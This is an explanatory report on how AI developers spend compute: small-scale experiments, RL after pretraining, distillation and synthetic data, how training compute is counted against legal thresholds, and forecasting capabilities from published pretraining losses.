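Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large run, so they try to settle every choice beforehand by testing it on models small enough to train many times. These choices include the architecture, the mixture of training data and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the work as a series of steps in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the ideas that worked to a core training run.

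### Testing one idea

Small tests use very little compute. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, compute rises with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million parameters or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new architecture would improve a planned run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It trains the old and new versions at several sizes, with 20 tokens per parameter, and tries many settings at each size to compare both versions at their best. It then works out how much more compute the old version would need to match the new one. A gain of 1.40 means the old version would need 40% more compute. The gains below are invented, but the FLOP per run are calculated with the usual rule (6 × parameters ×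 tokens).

| Parameters | FLOP per run | Settings tried per version | FLOP for both versions | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 256 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.40 |
| 400 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 64 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.30 |
| 1.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 16 | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 1.21 |
| 6.4 billion (test run) | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 1 | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 1.13 |
| 900 billion (planned run) | 10²⁶ | – | – | 0.87 (extrapolated) |

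The gain shrinks by about 7% with each fourfold increase in size. A curve fitted to the three smallest sizes predicts a gain of 1.13 at the next size, and a test run at that size confirms it. At full scale the same curve predicts 0.87, so the new architecture would waste about 13% of the planned run. A developer who had tested only the smallest size would have expected a 40% improvement.

The series takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP in total, less than one four-thousandth of the planned run. In 2024 OpenAI seems to have used about nine times as much compute on other research as on final runs. To use that much on series like this one, a developer would have to test about 40,000 ideas for each final run, or 13,000 if its experiments used chips a third as efficiently as the final run. Small tests alone therefore cannot explain so much research compute. Bigger tests could, because a single run at a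 tenth of the planned compute uses as much as 440 of these series.

### Why small tests mislead

Some changes give a small model something that a larger one would learn from its data anyway, so the benefit shrinks as models grow. In other cases the result was wrong even for the small model, often because of the training settings used. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked whether their losses followed a scaling law. When they tried 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not fit a reliable curve. With 64 settings they could see a scaling law, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

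Small models need this much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A quick comparison of two small models may therefore show only which one happened to get better settings.

The best-known disagreement about scaling laws arose partly in this way. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than data, and several developers trained large models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both equally. According to Lourie and colleagues, later researchers traced the discrepancy to details that matter most in small models, such as how Kaplan's team had tuned its settings.

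Good settings for a small model also have to be converted for a large one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that if a developer multiplies them by a fixed ratio, the large model is not guaranteed to beat the small one. A method called µP does better, but *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) notes that it mainly handles larger models, does not directly address larger datasets, and offers limited guidance on settings other than the learning rate.

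Even careful experiments may not settle what works best at full scale. Lourie and colleagues tested where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a reasonable range. The original design put them after each block, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with about 1,500 small runs, which together used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

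Their extrapolations, however, depended on what they assumed about the lowest loss each design could reach. The newer design stayed ahead at every size if they assumed the same limit for both, but the older one eventually overtook it, at sizes beyond any they had tested, if they let the limits differ. They preferred the newer design because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had measured. This is a sensible judgement, but only a larger run can confirm it.

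Changes to the data are even harder to test on small models. Two models trained on different data can have the same pretraining loss but different abilities, so loss is not a useful way to compare them. Performance on tasks is often too irregular to extrapolate, and in earlier work Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. This may be why Meta tested new datasets for Llama 3 on a model with 8 billion parameters rather than a much smaller one.

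### What past innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, grouped into six categories. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the compute spent training every model in it, where the paper gave enough detail. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips.

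| Category | Number | Example | Compute for the example's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Data and tokenisation | 4 | Finishing training on high-quality data (2024) | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Cheaper training steps | 7 | FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Scaling laws | 2 | Chinchilla (2022) | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Training across many chips | 9 | ZeRO (2019) | Negligible |
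| Training process | 6 | Multi-token prediction (2024) | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Most of these experiments were small. A single H100 at 35% utilisation could repeat all the training in the original Transformer paper in about 32 hours. The largest, multi-token prediction, used about 1% as much compute as pretraining the largest Llama 3. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they carry out the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that they ran faster. But some of those nine needed a lot of hardware, including one method for splitting a model across chips that required the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

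The FLOP used for innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Both rates are well above the roughly 1.3-fold annual improvement in computing per dollar, so researchers were also spending more money.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on compute would have ruled out. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

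This conclusion is less reassuring for anyone worried about caps, and more encouraging for anyone who wants to use them, because a cap would have blocked mostly recent innovations. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP per innovation would have allowed exactly half of Barnett's list, including 12 of the 15 innovations from before 2022 but only 6 of the 21 since then, and none of the eight from 2024. The hardware result probably makes caps look too lenient, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations, and the missing ones include all eight from 2024.

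However, these figures measure what researchers used when compute was plentiful, and they could have managed with less. Barnett discusses one version of a cap that would give each developer a new allowance of 10²¹ FLOP every month. A team that spread its experiments over a year could then have developed 25 of the 36 innovations. If current trends continue, he expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might therefore slow progress, even though it would be far below the size of a frontier training run.

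The largest uncertainty is how much research the papers leave out. The experiments in Barnett's table total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4% of what Meta used to pretrain the largest Llama 3. If this were all the research frontier models required, final runs would dominate research budgets. But Barnett notes that his method misses failed experiments and much of the later work of testing ideas at scale. It also excludes post-training and anything companies kept secret. Under a strict cap, researchers could probably still discover many ideas, but they would find it much harder to learn which ones work in a very large model.

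### How much to spend on experiments

A simple model shows how far the search for better methods can explain the size of research budgets. Suppose a developer has a budget B and spends X of it on experiments, which multiply the efficiency of training by X^a. The final run gets the remaining B − X. The effective compute of the finished model, meaning its compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, is then proportional to

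X^a × (B − X).

Spending more on experiments makes the final run more efficient but also smaller. The two effects balance when a × (B − X) = X, which gives

X/B = a/(1 + a).

If a = 1, doubling the spending on experiments doubles training efficiency, and the developer should spend half its budget on experiments. For a 90% share to be optimal, a would have to be 9. Doubling the spending on experiments would then make training 512 times as efficient, which is implausible for a single model.

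Past trends suggest that a is much closer to 1. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If experiment compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as in his data, and caused all of that progress, a would be about 1.2 and the best share about 54%. With fourfold growth, the recent rate at OpenAI, a would be about 0.8 and the share 44%. Both calculations probably overstate a, because some of the progress came from having more researchers.

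The model above assumes that each finding improves only one AI model, but developers can often reuse findings. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both used the Transformer architecture seven years after its invention. Suppose that each finding improves n successive AI models, that the compute for later training runs comes from later budgets, and that the developer values the same percentage improvement equally in each AI model. The best share of compute for experiments is then na/(1 + na). With a = 1, it rises from 50% for one AI model to 75% for three and 90% for nine. Nine is probably too many for most findings, since better methods replace them and competitors copy them.

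The rest of the gap comes from experimental compute not spent on testing ideas, such as unreleased models, synthetic data and idle chips. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI does not separate these items. If they made up half of the research budget, experiments would account for 40% and final runs for 10%. The model could produce that 4-to-1 ratio if a = 1 and findings last for four models.

A company pays for its chips even between final runs, so an experiment that would not justify renting extra chips can still be worth running on chips that would otherwise sit unused.

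OpenAI saw something similar in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers quickly found other experiments to run, and the allocation to other models rose by 17%. That increase offset about 85% of the drop. (These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the chips.)

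### What AI agents change

Both chips and labor limit how many experiments a developer can run. Someone has to design each experiment, write the code, launch it and deal with whatever breaks, and AI agents now do a growing part of this work. OpenAI published figures on the agents' work in November, in a second report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole increase.

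Agents' success also depended heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring is especially useful for experiments, because an agent that notices a failing run at night can prevent hours of wasted chip time.

Running the agents also takes compute. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, more than double the September figure. The average must have been at least $3,200 a day, so a thousand researchers would use at least $800 million worth over 250 working days. This is small compared with the roughly $22 billion that OpenAI may be spending on experimental compute in 2026, and running the agents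 probably costs OpenAI less than the list price.

OpenAI's use of coding agents may not stay small for long. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson of Epoch AI finds that the value of this use has recently doubled about once a month. At that rate, $800 million a year would pass $22 billion in about five months. Either the growth will slow soon or agents will start to take compute from the experiments they are meant to support.

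In the allocation model, agents justify spending a larger share of compute on experiments only if they increase a, the return on additional experimental compute. If they just make every experiment twice as informative, the final run becomes more efficient, but the best share stays at a/(1 + a). Agents might increase a at a company that has more chips than its researchers can use well.

It is unclear whether agents have led to many more experiments so far. OpenAI said in September that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but that its available compute had also grown significantly. In the LessWrong thread *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) interprets a chart in the November report as showing that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, although agent use had risen about 900% since July. At Anthropic, by contrast, the independent evaluator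 METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of a recent acceleration in benchmark progress.

One possible explanation for the plateau is that researchers have run short of chips rather than time. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. In its November survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents, but only 30% of its compute. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers value a given share of their team's compute more than the same share of its headcount.

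Another explanation is that agents are better at running experiments than at choosing them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

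## Training that continues between releases

A developer that has finished pretraining a model can keep training it for a year or more, and release a new version whenever it has improved enough. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes how this typically works. One team spends several months on the next pretraining run while other teams try to improve the most recent base model (a pretrained model that has had no post-training). Their improvements usually come out as minor versions, and a new base often comes out as a major one. Some developers may not wait for pretraining to finish if a model built on the partly trained new base already beats the one built on the old base.

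### The reinforcement learning loop

Much of the training between releases is RL. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, explained the process in June 2025 using GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. It repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as a programming problem, and makes several separate attempts at it.
2. A program or another model scores each attempt. For a programming problem, this can be as simple as running some tests.
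3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group. It then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model makes the next set of attempts.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task and two of them pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so the passes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A task is therefore useful only while the model passes some attempts and fails others, so developers have to keep supplying harder ones. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are tasks packaged with the tools and scoring they need.

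The loop has no built-in end point. A developer stops when progress slows, good tasks run out or it wants to release something, and it can start again the next day.

### Why RL mostly keeps chips busy with inference

Generating attempts is inference, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and learning from them is training, which takes 6. (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds another 2 for methods that run a fixed reference copy of the model over the same text.) If the model learns from every attempt, inference takes a quarter of the FLOP. If the developer discards three attempts out of four, generation takes 8 FLOP for every 6 spent on learning, so inference takes more than half of the total.

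Inference takes a much larger share of the chips' time, because a model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At two bytes per parameter, generating a single attempt at a time needs only about one operation per byte, so the chip would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

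Developers get around this by generating many attempts at once, so that each read serves all of them. But long attempts take up a lot of memory, which limits how many fit on a chip. Attempts also finish at different times, and those that use tools have to wait for a program to compile or a web page to load.

Suppose generating reaches 3% of peak speed and learning reaches 30%. For each token, generating takes 2 ÷ 0.03 = 67 units of chip time and learning takes 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20. Generating takes up 77% of the time, even though it is only 25% of the FLOP. Overall utilisation is about 9%, which is within the 5–20% that Denain and Wu assumed for RL.

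*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides RL compute into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model, and recommends that researchers report this division along with the total. This is sensible because two runs with the same total can divide it very differently.

RL is also easier than pretraining to spread over several sites. In pretraining, the chips have to combine their results after every step, so developers usually keep them close together with very fast connections. In RL, the chips that generate attempts need only the tasks and a recent copy of the model, and they send back text and scores. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit connection. That delay is short if attempts take several minutes, but distant chips may still be using a slightly outdated copy of the model, and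 training works less well if the copy is too old. Forethought similarly notes that inference for customers is much easier than training to divide between locations.

### RL's share of training compute

The first reasoning models needed little RL compute. Epoch AI and the DeepMind newsletter compare GPT-4o with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI announced in September 2024. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. They guess that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using that compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

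The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of RL, because o1 also used more compute on each answer. It was also based on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which was uncertain at the time. OpenAI's recently published loss figures support this assumption, since they show the same pretraining loss for both models.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that went straight from pretraining to RL, is a cleaner example. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 RL steps. The RL took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described developers' spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining, but this is no longer true of some models.

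| Model | Year | RL compute compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | Less than 10% | Epoch AI's guess |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 2025 | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | More than 100% | Statement by its developer, Cursor |
| Beam | 2026 | About 230% in chip-hours, probably much less in FLOP | Calculated from Reflection's report |

Cursor makes a coding tool and has its own model, Composer. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor used 20 times more RL for Composer 1.5 than for the previous version, on the same base model. The article does not specify whether Cursor compared FLOP or chip-hours, which could matter a great deal.

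Beam's chip-hours don't show that most of its training FLOP went to RL. RL took more than twice as many chip-hours as pretraining, but at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, its 100 million attempts would match pretraining's FLOP only if they averaged about 175,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. If they averaged 30,000 tokens, RL would have used about 17% as many FLOP as pretraining, and utilisation during RL would have been about 1%. Reflection's attempts may have been longer than 30,000 tokens.

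RL compute has grown more slowly than its early pace suggested. Even at tenfold every five months, the slow end of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, it would have grown 10,000-fold in the twenty months after o1. RL would now use many times more compute than pretraining, and the ratios for Cursor's Composer and Reflection's Beam are far lower than that. Epoch AI had expected a slowdown, because once RL makes up much of the total training budget, it cannot keep growing faster than that budget. Neither Cursor nor Reflection is among the largest developers, whose ratios are not public.

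Research gives mixed guidance on how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from small models, some with only 20 million parameters. It finds that extra pretraining is the better use of a small budget, and that RL should get a larger share as the budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which also includes a stage of training on worked examples, RL's best share rises and then falls as the budget grows, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

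The two results may not hold at the scale of frontier models, and both are about training one model once. A developer that builds several releases on one base model does the pretraining once but does RL for each release, so RL could take most of its total training compute even if pretraining takes the largest share for any single model.

### Compute spent on other models

Some of the compute that improves a model is not part of that model's own training run, because the developer or another company used it on a different model.

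Synthetic data is the simplest case. Microsoft used text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, to train phi-4. If the generating model is ten times larger than the one being trained, generating each token takes 3.3 times as much compute as training on it once, or 6.7 times if the developer discards half the text. Generating phi-4's data took much less, about 25% of the compute used for pretraining. The share can be this low because developers can train a model on the same synthetic text many times, and because much of the model's training data comes from elsewhere.

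The inference used in newer methods is harder to count. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot had models generate entire post-training environments, including the tools, the tasks and the criteria for scoring them. Developers also use models to judge the quality of existing text and filter out the worst, or to add missing steps to a mathematics solution. In these cases a lot of inference may produce very little new text, so counting the tokens a model trained on would miss most of that inference.

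Forethought explains how inference can produce better training data. A model can write many proofs or programs, and the developer keeps only those that a checker confirms are correct. Essays have no such checker, but the model can write many drafts, revise them several times and keep the best. Training the next model on this material gives it some of the ability that the first model had only when it used a lot of compute on each answer.

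A developer can then repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program used it thousands of times to look ahead. The two together played much better than the network alone. DeepMind had them play 25,000 games against themselves, trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and started again with the better network. Each new network was the old one with more training, so counting them as separate models was only a convention. Go has clear winners, and it is less certain how much the same process can improve models in fields where their work is hard to check.

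Distillation uses a larger model more directly. The small model, the student, learns to match the probabilities that the large one, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than the correct token alone. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute as training the teacher.

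The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to run it over the student's training text. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth, which it did not release alongside them. It trained one of the smaller models, Maverick, while Behemoth was still in training. Counting only Maverick's own training would leave out the larger run.

The teacher model can also belong to another company, as in MiniMax's reported use of Claude, so a company's product can supply training data to a competitor. It is much less clear how much frontier developers train on their own customers' conversations and coding sessions.

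Reward models, the models that score attempts in RL, are another such investment. Training one may involve generating and judging millions of answers. Running one can also take a lot of compute. If it is as large as the model it scores, it needs 2 FLOP per parameter to read each token, as much as the other model needed to write it. Reward models can matter a great deal. OpenAI researchers, for example, partly credited a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer can use a good reward model for several generations of models, so there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

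### Several releases from one base

Outsiders had little evidence about which models shared a base until late 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed with its own. As Kaplan explains, pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so two releases with the same base should have the same loss, however much their abilities differ.

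Some models from the same company have identical or nearly identical losses. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, and o3, the next large reasoning model, has 0.902. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have 0.279, though their benchmark scores rose with each release. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both have 0.250. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so their figures are not comparable. Two separate runs could reach the same loss by chance or because they used the same recipe, but a shared base is the simpler explanation.

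OpenAI seems to have used one base model for a long time. In a later report, SemiAnalysis writes that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base, and that for 18 months OpenAI's models improved through post-training alone. If so, OpenAI completed GPT-5's pretraining before May 2024, some fifteen months before GPT-5's release. The loss figures broadly fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

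The measurements are open to some doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. These problems matter more for the long-term trend than for the near-identical figures of GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

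A small drop in loss between versions may come from continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing base model on more text. In backslashN's thread, Nesov infers from the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do this. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining, and that Opus 5 may be an earlier stage of the run that produced Opus 5.5.

If he is right about Fable, the extra training behind this minor version update may have been substantial. Fable's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 between versions 5 and 5.2. Under the 2020 scaling law, loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, so a drop of that size takes about three times as much effective compute. If longer training accounted for the whole drop, Anthropic would have used about twice as much compute to update the base as to create it. This estimate is rough, because better data or methods probably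 account for some of the improvement and the 2020 exponent may not apply to Anthropic's models.

Shankar gave each model a multiple-choice quiz about events on particular days, taken from Wikipedia, and looked for the date after which its answers became much worse. That date seemed to be around the end of December 2025 for all Claude models from Opus 4.7 up to those available in August 2026, so he concludes that they came from one pretraining run. The GPT-5.6 family answered accurately about later events than GPT-5.5 did, so he infers that OpenAI built the family on a separate base model, finished around late February 2026.

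A shared cutoff is weaker evidence than a shared loss, because a developer can train several base models on the same collection of text. The shared cutoff also conflicts with Nesov's guess that Opus 5 came from a newer run than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's stated cutoff for Opus 5 is May 2026, which would support Nesov's guess, but Shankar found that the model's knowledge ended no later than that of the older models. Nesov also suggests that Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 by combining continued pretraining with distillation from the base of its larger Mythos model. In that case, Opus 4.8 would not have come from a single run.

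There is good evidence that both companies have released several models from one base, and it is plausible that both keep training their bases between releases. Which Claude model descends from which is still guesswork.

Researchers are also testing whether to keep the stages of training separate. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examines how early in pretraining developers can start RL. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares training in stages with a unified method that mixes ordinary text prediction into the RL updates. The unified method did better at small and large budgets, but training in stages was sometimes better at budgets in between. Kaplan warns that if an agreement limited only pretraining, developers might adopt something similar by moving text prediction into the RL stage, so that they could do much the same training while calling it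 RL.

### Where one model's training ends

Measures of training compute can depend heavily on what one counts, as a hypothetical model family shows. A developer pretrains a base with 200 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. It releases version 1.0 after a little RL and version 1.1 after some more. For version 1.2, it returns to the base, continues pretraining on another 10 trillion tokens and does new RL on the result. Version 1.3 adds more RL to version 1.2. The developer then distils version 1.3 into a small model with 20 billion parameters, using 15 trillion tokens.

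The pretraining and distillation figures follow from the usual rules. Generating the synthetic data takes a quarter as much compute as the first pretraining run, as it did for phi-4. The other figures are assumptions.

| Use of compute | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data for the base | 0.75 |
| Pretraining the base | 3.0 |
| RL for version 1.0 | 0.3 |
| More RL for version 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Continued pretraining for version 1.2 | 1.2 |
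| New RL for version 1.2 | 1.5 |
| More RL for version 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Training and running reward models | 0.5 |
| Running version 1.3 as the teacher | 0.6 |
| Training the small model | 0.18 |

The training compute of version 1.3 and of the small model could then be any of the following:

| What is counted | Version 1.3 (10²⁵ FLOP) | Small model (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| New training for this release only | 1.8 | 0.18 |
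| All training that led to its parameters | 7.5 | 0.18 |
| Also synthetic data, reward models and running the teacher | 8.75 | 0.78 |
| Also everything that went into the teacher | 8.75 | 9.53 |
| The whole family | 10.73 | 10.73 |

Depending on what is counted, the total varies sixfold for version 1.3 and sixtyfold for the small model. Only the broadest count exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several American laws. The balance between pretraining and RL changes too. For version 1.0 the developer used ten times as much compute for pretraining as for RL, but over the whole family it used slightly more for RL (4.5 against 4.2).

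Counting only the small model's own training makes it look like a minor project, even though most of what it can do comes from a model that took over forty times as much compute to train. But if the developer distilled five small models from version 1.3 and added the teacher's compute to each, it would count the same pretraining run five times, and its total would be several times larger than the compute it actually used. Epoch AI raises the same question about a large model that writes synthetic data for a smaller one, and leaves it open. The developer could avoid choosing between the two methods by publishing the separate items, as in the first table.

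The choice also affects how to read Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL. The counts of version 1.3 in the second table all include RL too, and they range from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

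## Forecasting capabilities from the size of training runs

Forecasters have usually predicted how capable AI will become by extrapolating the training compute of the largest models, adding expected gains in efficiency, and estimating how well a model with that much training should perform. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 let outsiders check more of the steps between compute and performance.

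### From compute to a test score

Forecasters start with training compute, which has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010 in Epoch AI's data. Training methods also become more efficient, and Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Forecasters combine the two trends in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If today's methods are nine times as efficient as those of two years ago, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, measured against the older methods. At these rates, effective compute grows by a factor of about 13 a year (4.4 × 3).

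The efficiency figure is much less certain than the compute figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the published training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year rather than threefold. But the largest runs in the study used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and frontier developers have private methods and data, so the developers' gains may well be larger.

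The next step converts effective compute into pretraining loss. A model assigns a probability to each token in a text based on the tokens before it, and loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 40% after the first three words, its loss on that token is 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

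The 2020 scaling law then gives

new loss = old loss × (growth in effective compute)^−0.05,

so thirteenfold growth in a year should cut loss by about 12%.

Finally, the forecaster maps loss to benchmark scores, using earlier models as a guide. A convenient target is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

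Suppose a forecaster had used this method in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to predict OpenAI's best model of August 2025, 29 months later. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.986 and an ECI score of 118.6, and GPT-4 had 0.913 and 125.8, so each fall of 0.01 in loss was worth about one point. (Neither set of figures existed in public then, but the forecaster could have used similar ones.)

| Step | Forecast for August 2025 | GPT-5 |
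|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably less than GPT-4.5, so below 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Growth in effective compute since GPT-4 | 510-fold | Unknown |
| Pretraining loss | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| ECI score | 150 | 150 |

The final forecast matches the actual score exactly, even though the steps leading to it are wrong. OpenAI used less compute than the trend implied and the model's loss barely fell, yet the score rose. The match is also partly luck, because the same method would have given 133 with the ECI score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (121.9), and 146 with Patel and Han's slower gain in efficiency.

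### What the two companies published

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's losses on 22 November 2026. OpenAI had tested each model on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. These are some of the values, as listed in 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026):

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.986 |
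| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.893 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.848 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.783 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

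The standard method is much less accurate for the slow period between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than for the faster one later. It predicts a 27% fall in loss for the first period, but loss fell only 2%. For the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it predicts an 11% fall, and loss fell 14%. The method's exponent of 0.05 may not suit OpenAI's code, since Kaplan and colleagues measured it on ordinary web text, but a wrong exponent would not explain why the pace changed.

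A simple explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of spare chips for larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a new base model from around March 2026 in much the same way. gw offers this explanation only as a baseline for judging others. Pachocki's account is compatible with it, since he attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a small part to AI automating the work.

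Testing this would require knowing how much compute each model took to train. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but neither company has published that figure for each model.

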